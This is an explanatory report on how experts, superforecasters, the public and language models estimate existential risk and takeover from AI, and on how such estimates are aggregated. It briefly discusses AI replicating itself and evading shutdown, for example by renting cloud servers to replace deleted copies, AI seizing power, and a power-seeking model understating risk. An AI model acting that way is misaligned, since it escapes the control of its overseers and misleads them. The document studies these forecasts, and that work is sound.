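FRI recruited 11 sceptics from the XPT who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasons well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected each to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. The sceptics read introductory material on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's position. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31.

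The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics. They were encouraged by how seriously governments and the public were starting to take the danger after OpenAI released GPT-4.

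Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem, because each side could list the other's best arguments. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned case left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Soares had made the same point against Carlsmith, and it counters the sceptics' own leading argument, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. So the sceptics may have understood the concerned group's individual arguments better than the outlook behind them.

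### The search for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate of the larger risk. FRI wanted cruxes that would have answers by 2030, so that people would not have to wait until 2100 to learn who was closer to the truth. The participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks FRI turned roughly 11 of the best into forecasting questions, on which people spent about ten minutes each, and it chose four for an hour's work. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the answer were yes. FRI then worked out the risk if the answer were no from

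P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe, given yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe, given no)

Someone might put the overall risk at 20% and give a question a 35% chance of a yes. If a yes would raise their estimate of the risk to 28%, a no must lower it to about 16%.

The table gives the groups' medians for five of the questions. The figures in a row need not come from the same person.

| Question, with an answer by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
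|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
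| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 24% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

Learning the answer to a question can bring two people's estimates closer together on average only if they disagree about the answer beforehand. If both gave "yes" the same probability, each person's average estimate after learning the answer would equal their current one, so the average gap would stay the same. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an ideal case. Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it did not. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would almost eliminate their 39-point disagreement.

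Nothing like this turned up. The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate by itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". Learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1%.

The question is also ambiguous. A commenter on another copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether evading shutdown meant renting servers from several cloud companies, so that new copies of the AI could replace a deleted one, or breaking into secure private computing centres, which would be much harder. Even if a sceptic and a concerned participant give "yes" the same chance, they will revise their estimates differently if the sceptic imagines a yes on a technicality and the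 concerned participant imagines an AI system resisting powerful governments.

AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics by 2026. Both groups had given this low odds, but by their own account it should hardly change their views of the danger. Faster economic growth or laws requiring safety tests would not change the median participant's view in either group. Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. FRI thinks this is probably because they would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence, though simple deference could have the same effect.

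Events up to 2030 could teach people more than the 5% figure suggests. FRI tested the cruxes one at a time and did not ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together. Consistency also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later believing it is 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. FRI's other measure, which compares a crux with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen, gives low scores even to useful questions. A concerned participant might think a crux 20% likely and expect it to lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 6%. That crux would score about 5%, though few pieces of news about AI would be as welcome.

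### Disagreement about when

The two groups agreed much more about how capable AI will become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the medians imply that its probability once such AI exists is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. This gap is as wide as the one between their unconditional estimates, so the disagreement has very little to do with whether powerful AI will arrive this century.

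The two groups disagreed more about what happens afterwards, and how fast. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. This was the study's closest question to one about takeover, although the change didn't have to be unwelcome. One commenter wondered whether it would include people choosing to follow AI advisers that really represented their interests.

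The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, to a group of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being. Karger takes the closeness of these estimates to show that many sceptics expect the same dangers as the concerned, but later. However, FRI had extended the horizon and used a much longer list of outcomes at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from each change.

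A survey after the XPT allows a cleaner comparison because its questions differed only in the deadline. Participants had to assume that AGI exists by 2070. AI experts put the probability of human extinction at 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, while superforecasters put it at 1% and 3%. The extra century reduced the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' from six to a little over two. Hadshar also reports that assuming AGI more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk for 2100, from 0.225% to 1%. That comparison is less reliable because the later question did not specify AI as the cause, and superforecasters in the main tournament had already put extinction from any cause at 1%.

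Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of the remaining disagreement to broader worldviews. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals of most continents, after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on FRI's summary suggested that their position requires this, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, while those who expect continuity can point to the past. Another replied that this was probably the explanation but still counted against the concerned, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. Both are right, but we can't tell from either point whether AI will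 be an exception.

### Takeovers outside the definition

In this study, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which either the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Most accounts of AI takeover would not meet this definition, because AI systems that seized power would probably build an enormous economy and might let millions of people live in it.

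One critic estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He gave two examples that it would exclude. In the first, AI systems kill billions of people in a violent seizure of power but leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources, which is still enough for a large population. In the second, AI systems partner with a powerful country, gain effective control of it and never find mass killing useful. A person with this view who put the probability of takeover at 35% would have answered about 9%, below the 10% that FRI expected of its concerned participants.

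FRI replied that it had wanted a broader definition but could not find satisfactory criteria for a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and that its concerned advisers had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough. The forecasts partly support the advisers' view. FRI also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the concerned group's median was 32%, not much above its figure for existential catastrophe. So these participants, unlike the critic, seem to have expected most mass killings by AI to end in extinction or collapse. But that question also leaves out bloodless takeovers. One of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because they had moved some probability from catastrophe, as FRI defined it, to takeover, so the study recorded a fall in risk even though that person's expectation of humanity losing control of the world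 may not have fallen at all.

The critic suggested testing instead whether the AI systems in charge could easily kill or torture people, even if they never did. FRI welcomed the idea. This test would distinguish having power from using it, but a forecaster would still have to decide whether humans had intended those systems to take over from them, and whether those humans would have regretted it.

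### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT and the adversarial collaboration each ended after a few months. In 2025 FRI set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. The experts are a broader group than the XPT's. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents: 97 policy researchers at think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry.

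A panel of this kind can track changes of opinion only on questions that it repeats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the eighth wave repeated, for the first time, a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. LEAP's forecasts of AI catastrophe come from the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and can't yet show how opinion is changing.

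The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe, defined by the same death toll as in the XPT. Participants gave separate answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

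| AI catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the 10% estimate for rapid progress is below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming any particular speed of progress. LEAP and the XPT asked different people, and only LEAP set out to recruit so many economists and policy researchers, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

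The gap between experts and superforecasters can also disappear or reverse when the outcome is less extreme. Asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters therefore expect AI to do serious harm, but in the XPT they doubted that the harm would reach a tenth of humanity. The written reasons in LEAP also distinguish between smaller and larger disasters. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of the world.

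### Speed and danger

Two people who disagree about the risk from AI may disagree about how fast it will improve, about how dangerous it will be when it does, or about both. An unconditional forecast mixes these together. With conditional forecasts, they can be separated:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe, given slow) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe, given rapid)

Two panelists can both accept LEAP's median risks for 2100, 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and still reach different totals. Ignoring intermediate rates of progress, a panelist who thinks rapid progress 10% likely arrives at 2.8%, and one who thinks it 90% likely arrives at 9.2%. They should largely agree about the risk by 2030, because they will have seen how fast AI improved. A third panelist also thinks rapid progress 90% likely but puts the risk at 0.2% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. This panelist's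 total is 0.92%, a tenth of the second's, and seeing how fast AI improves will not bring the second and third panelists' estimates together. The adversarial collaboration suggests that many of the deepest disagreements are of this kind.

The difference between 2% and 10% reflects more than speed, however, because a person imagining rapid progress may also imagine an arms race or careless developers. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that most participants answered conditional questions this way, by asking what else would be true if the condition held. LEAP's experts may therefore think AI catastrophe is five times as likely if progress is rapid without thinking that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth.

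The outcome being forecast, a death toll, is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use LEAP to measure takeover. Suppose one panelist puts takeover by 2100 at 18%, expects half of takeovers to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and adds 1% for terrorists with engineered diseases. That panelist answers 10%. Another puts takeover at 1%, expects every takeover to be that deadly, adds 9% for terrorists, and also answers 10%. Their estimates of takeover differ by a factor of 18, but LEAP would record the same answer for both. The question leaves out the largest share of takeover risk for panelists who think AI systems would have little reason to kill, and it misses gradual disempowerment entirely. Wave 9 did include a question about political power held by humans. Experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of the eight largest democracies would turn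 authoritarian by 2040.

### Predicting the panel instead of the event

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had to reword one of LEAP's early results. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose a particular scenario for AI progress by 2030 as the best match for what had happened, but FRI had presented the figure as the probability that experts gave to that scenario. Readers pointed out the difference in the comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, a blogger called titotal published a full analysis, and FRI corrected both the post and its report.

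The two quantities can differ widely. A panelist might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway. This panelist should answer 25%, despite giving rapid progress no chance. Another might give rapid progress a 40% chance and expect everyone to recognise it if it comes. For this panelist the most likely share is zero, because progress probably won't be rapid, and in that case nobody will say it was.

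FRI asked the question this way because no official statistic will show in 2030 whether AI progress was rapid. Somebody has to judge, and a panel of experts is a sensible choice. Reciprocal scoring and the crux about superforecasters changing their minds also use people's opinions in place of a fact that nobody can look up yet. A question about takeover would be even harder to settle from public records than one about progress. If a future panel agrees to settle it by vote, its members will be forecasting how the panel will vote, and their forecasts could rise because they expect one another to become more alarmed.

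## Estimates from the public and from language models

Pollsters have asked thousands of people whether AI will wipe out humanity, but they usually offer a few phrases, such as "somewhat likely" or "a moderate risk", instead of asking for a percentage. Each respondent decides what the phrases mean. The result is the share of people who chose each phrase, which readers can mistake for a probability. If 27% of voters think extinction is likely, that doesn't mean the public puts the chance of extinction at 27%.

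### Polls about likelihood

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026 said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who called extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI off their list. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives. Some respondents may also have said "likely" to express unease, without meaning that the chance was above 50%.

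Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September. 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*. The remaining 15% presumably didn't know.

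Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gets its 63% by adding the top three answers. Including people who see a very small risk would raise the figure to 78%, and excluding those who see a moderate risk would lower it to 37%. The answers also mix two scales. "Almost certainly" is a prediction, whereas a "moderate risk" of something so terrible could mean 2% to one person and 30% to another. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% has to call it a significant risk because that is the closest answer available.

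The poll followed Coxon's resignation post, which had drawn over 110 million views by 9 September, according to Axios. The news may well have raised the poll's figures, but comparing them with The Argument's June figures can't show by how much, because the questions differ.

A poll majority calling an outcome "likely" can mean little. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults for Yahoo in October 2025, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep getting better without ever becoming more intelligent than people. Yet Android Central's report on the poll is titled *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). If most respondents did also call AI destroying humanity likely, more than a tenth must have called both outcomes likely. Their answers could be consistent if they expect other humans to destroy humanity with AI's help, but "somewhat likely" is also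 an easy answer to give to almost any statement about the future.

Other polls attach a condition. In Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who expects those safeguards could agree and still expect no harm. An older UK poll by Public First, listed in PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, is one of the few to produce a percentage. Respondents gave a 9% probability that humans will go extinct because of AI.

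### Worry, rankings and policy

Polls that measure worry give higher figures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 38% of US adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The total of 73% can't be converted into a probability, and neither can the AI researchers' ratings of concern.

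How much worry people report also depends heavily on how the question is worded. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, only 41% were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. That question didn't name AI, and saying that something would end humanity is a stronger claim than saying it could threaten humanity's survival.

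Quinnipiac came closer to the subject of takeover by asking which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents chose humans by 52% to 33%. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), though, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Harming people is far short of taking power from humanity, and none of these polls asked how likely a takeover is.

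Rankings of extinction risks don't give probabilities. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult US citizens chose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible can still answer this question.

Reports sometimes confuse support for a policy with belief in a risk. 72news.ru reports that 47.7% of Americans see risks in the uncontrolled development of AI, but this appears to be the 48% who, according to The Blaze, wanted to pause development.

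### Whether the public is more alarmed than experts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has asked members of the public for numerical estimates, which allow a closer comparison with experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked LEAP's public sample how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. FRI reports that the public's answer was 35%, well below the answers of the experts and superforecasters. For extinction, the best comparison is a survey in which FRI asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, the same questions as the XPT participants.

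| Outcome | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Human extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 2% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from any cause, by 2100 | 5% | 6% | 1% |

The typical member of the public is less alarmed than the typical expert on all three questions. Compared with superforecasters, the public thinks a serious accident or attack is half as likely but extinction is about five times as likely. LEAP forecasters mostly expected harm to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and 50 deaths is a low threshold for either. The public's estimate for accidents and attacks may be lower because people who associate AI risk with films about robots don't think of events like a power grid failure.

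A median of 2% is compatible with 17% of Americans saying that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, because a median does not depend on how extreme the highest answers are. If "almost certainly" means at least 90%, those 17% bring the public's mean to at least 15%, even if everyone else answers zero. AI researchers had a mean of about 16% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but only around one in 20 of them gave a probability above 70%. So a larger share of the public than of AI researchers may feel sure of catastrophe, though the researchers answered three years earlier and chose their own numbers.

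The public's record on other questions is a reason to give its estimates less weight. *Assessing near-term accuracy* compares forecasts on 38 of the XPT's short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both substantially outperformed educated members of the public. This is little direct evidence about the accuracy of extinction forecasts, but people who struggle to forecast the next three years are unlikely to do better over the next 80.

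### Percentages and "1 in X"

FRI asked the same members of the public again in a different format. It showed them a list of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance of extinction.

| Median answer | As a percentage | As "1 in X", beside examples |
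|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

The estimate for AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million deaths on average, and a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. A government that relied on the higher estimate would make AI safety one of its highest priorities, while one that relied on the lower estimate might spend little on it.

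Asking for a percentage may raise people's answers, because few people think of typing 0.00001% and percentages are most familiar from things like elections, where the answer is rarely below 1%. But the lower figure isn't necessarily what people really believe. Karger told 80,000 Hours that many people who give a low number don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI causing extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

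But the lower figure has problems too. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. They may have meant only that extinction is very unlikely. In that case, the answer of 1 in 30 million depends on which examples FRI included, and a list that stopped at 1 in 10,000 would have produced a much higher estimate.

FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its result doesn't show the effect of each. One commenter suggested showing some people the rare events as percentages and showing others common events in the "1 in X" format. If the examples matter most, the people who saw rare events would give lower estimates.

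Research on risk perception suggests that the format alone has some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than a chance of 1 in 20. Someone who wants to convey a slight risk might therefore give a lower probability in the "1 in X" format than as a percentage. This effect seems far too weak to produce a 600,000-fold change, so the examples probably caused most of it.

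Merely asking people about extinction can also distort their answers. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a pattern in which people treat very unlikely events as impossible until someone asks about them, and then overestimate their probability.

Examples can improve an estimate when there is a right answer. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and moved to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure helped because deaths from lightning and from stings are similar kinds of event, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether AI systems will seek power.

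At the time of the interview, FRI had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting on the results in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. The superforecasters in the XPT gave AI extinction by 2030 a 0.0001% chance, so they do enter tiny numbers when asked for a percentage. But even an effect a thousand times smaller on experts than on the public would shrink the experts' estimates 600-fold, turning 3% into 1 in 20,000. Testing this would be cheap, and until someone does, every expert median below about 10% is in some doubt.

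### The Harvard audience

In 2026, two teams reused the broad AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put it to people at a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March. Soares, the MIRI president who gave the highest estimate among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, spoke for 13 minutes about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions.

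About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The bands make the change in the median look larger than it was, since 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Of the others, 29 moved up and six moved down.

Even the starting figure is ten times the AI researchers' median of 5%. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, since people who choose to attend a talk with that title are unlikely to be typical. Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using wording from earlier polls. Before the lecture, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

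Kestin and Soares also changed the question, asking for a conditional forecast that assumed AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who answers 50% on that assumption, but thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will intervene and that intervention would cut the risk to 10%, has an unconditional estimate of 34%. Respondents also chose from seven bands, with "roughly a coin flip" in the middle, where people with no firm view tend to settle. One band, labelled "very unlikely or impossible", covered all probabilities below 5%, where nearly half of the AI researchers' answers might fall.

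Newcomers to the subject moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The short texts in Field's experiment had no clear effect on AI experts. An hour with a persuasive speaker is a stronger influence than five minutes of reading, but Field also had a comparison group, which Kestin and Soares lacked. Kestin and Soares's respondents answered the same question twice in one evening and could easily guess which way the speaker hoped their answers would change. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some left because the talk had not convinced them, the real shift was smaller.

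### Asking 241 language models

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers on 6 November, without giving them web access. He asked each model five times at every available setting for how long it reasons before answering, and averaged the five answers.

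| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number answering | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from the mean) | 23 points | 4.6 points |

The models agreed with one another far more than the researchers did. Averaging five answers per model removes only a little of the variation. Judging by the spread of repeated answers, single answers would have had a standard deviation of about six points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

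Kauk also asked the models what the primary cause would most likely be if the catastrophe happened. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of the answers, and a race between companies or countries for 10%. Accidents within organisations made up about 1%, and almost no answers named malicious use. These answers differ from those of the Americans in Quinnipiac's poll, most of whom were more concerned about people using AI to do harm. However, Quinnipiac asked about harm in general, and a malicious person can do harm more easily than end humanity.

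The 88% is the share of answers that ranked loss of control first, not the probability that it would be the main cause, so multiplying it by 10% does not give the models' estimate of AI takeover. A model that gave loss of control a 40% chance of being the main cause, and the other three causes 20% each, would always rank loss of control first. With a total risk of 10%, its estimate for loss of control would be 4%.

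Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates were closer together. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released later. Estimates did rise with price, from 7% for a typical model at $0.03 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to 13.2% at $16. More expensive models are usually more capable, so this could mean that greater capability leads to higher estimates. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than those from American developers. Longer reasoning hardly changed the best guess, though it raised the upper end of the range that models gave as plausible.

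### Evidence or echo

Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The question and the researchers' answers to it had been public for years, so both may have been in the models' training data. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and they may have relied on such sources in others without mentioning them. Developers also train models to give measured answers to controversial questions, and answering 10% is a way to express concern without sounding extreme.

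If the models are repeating what people have written, asking more of them adds very little. Where the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasters is only as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to two. Nobody has measured the correlation for this question, but models that learned from much of the same text presumably share many of the same errors. Their close agreement is therefore not a sign that 10% is right.

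The link with price is harder to explain as simple repetition. Kauk raises the possibility that AI systems are beginning to understand their own abilities, in which case the better ones might have information about the danger that human authors lack. Models can to some degree predict which questions they will answer correctly and describe tendencies acquired in training. But this self-knowledge is unreliable, and the link has more ordinary explanations. Expensive models may have absorbed more of the specialist writing on AI risk, much of it by people who are very worried. Even reliable self-knowledge would cover only part of the question, because a model can't infer from its own abilities how governments will respond or what goals future systems will have. A model that intended to seek power would also have a reason to give a low estimate.

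Telling models to ignore human estimates doesn't make their answers independent of those estimates, because what they have read still affects the inputs they choose. Opper instructed 49 models to build their own mathematical models of the risk without using expert opinion, and their median estimate was 21%. It is no surprise that this is higher than Kauk's figure, since Opper's outcome was broader and included any catastrophic risk. Kauk proposes a better test, training models without the published estimates to see whether they still arrive at about 10%. Researchers could also check whether the risk that models state varies with their measured capability rather than their price.

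### Models in place of expert panels

Risk modellers have reason to want a substitute for experts, who are slow, expensive and hard to recruit. Jackson and colleagues also note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts, that is, estimates that match how often things happen. Kauk's survey took 3,330 queries, and anyone could repeat it every month.

His results are also a rough test of how well the substitution works, because the researchers and the models answered the same question. The models' median was twice the researchers', and their mean was about six percentage points lower. Many researchers think the risk is close to zero and a sizeable minority think it is above 30%, but hardly any model gave an answer near either. Missing this disagreement may be the most damaging error for a risk model, since modellers use the spread of expert opinion to represent uncertainty.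 If they used the language models' answers instead, a risk of 30% would look practically impossible.

Researchers have used language models as stand-ins for human respondents in other surveys, but Kauk notes that the opinions in a model's output depend on how its developers trained and aligned it. A company could change its model's estimate of AI risk with an update, deliberately or not, and nobody outside the company would know why it had changed. Experts can report unpublished information, such as what happened in a laboratory last week, and argue with one another about it, whereas a model without web access is limited to its training data and the prompt.

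Models could still help test a questionnaire before people see it. A researcher could give them the three AI Impacts wordings, or the same question as a percentage and as "1 in X", and look for inconsistent answers at almost no cost. People would have to answer the questions as well, since nobody knows whether wording affects models in the same way. The models' answers look much less promising as a way to track takeover risk. Newer models gave about the same estimate as older ones despite being far more capable, so an index based on their answers would probably have stayed near 10%.

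## Combining many estimates into one number

A benchmark built on judgements has to combine many answers into a few figures, a step called aggregation. The choice of formula matters a great deal when people disagree by factors of a hundred or more, as they do about AI takeover. Suppose five people put the probability of takeover by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. Standard formulas give combined estimates ranging from less than 2% to 23%.

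### Averages of probabilities and averages of odds

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = (0.1% + 1% + 5% + 20% + 90%) / 5 ≈ 23.2%

The median is 5%. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Dropping the top and bottom answers here gives (1% + 5% + 20%) / 3, or about 8.7%.

Another rule uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25 and 90% to odds of 9. The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

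o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and p = o / (1 + o)

For the five people, o is about 0.065 and p is about 6.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result. On that scale, a drop from 0.1% to 0.01% is about as large as a drop from 10% to 1%.

The table shows what happens to each rule when one person changes their answer.

| Rule | Original answers | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 0.1% becomes 0 | 5% becomes 10% | 90% becomes 99.9% |
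|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 23.2% | 23.2% | 23.2% | 24.2% | 25.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 10.3% | 8.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% | 1.6% | 0 | 7.1% | 14.4% |

The highest estimate contributes 18 of the mean's 23.2 percentage points. If the lowest estimate were a thousand times smaller, the mean would fall by only 0.02 points. The median depends on the middle estimate, and the trimmed mean on the estimates near the middle. An extreme enough estimate in either direction can dominate the geometric mean of odds, and a single estimate of 0% or 100% sets the result to that value, whatever the other estimates are.

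Analysts usually avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, used 1%, which is reasonable for ordinary political questions. If the lowest of the five answers were zero, replacing it with 1% would give a geometric mean of 9.4%, but replacing it with 0.0001% would give 1.6%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, at least one AI researcher in 20 answered zero or nearly zero, so a geometric mean of the survey's answers would depend heavily on the replacement the analyst chose.

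### When each average makes sense

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simple justification for the arithmetic mean. Suppose one of the five people has the right probability, the others add nothing useful, and you have no idea who is who. Each answer then has a one in five chance of being right, so your probability should be the arithmetic mean, 23.2%. The post also shows that averaging log odds can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose three people consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and each gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to the other two. Averaging the log odds gives 32.5% for every outcome, a total of about 97%.

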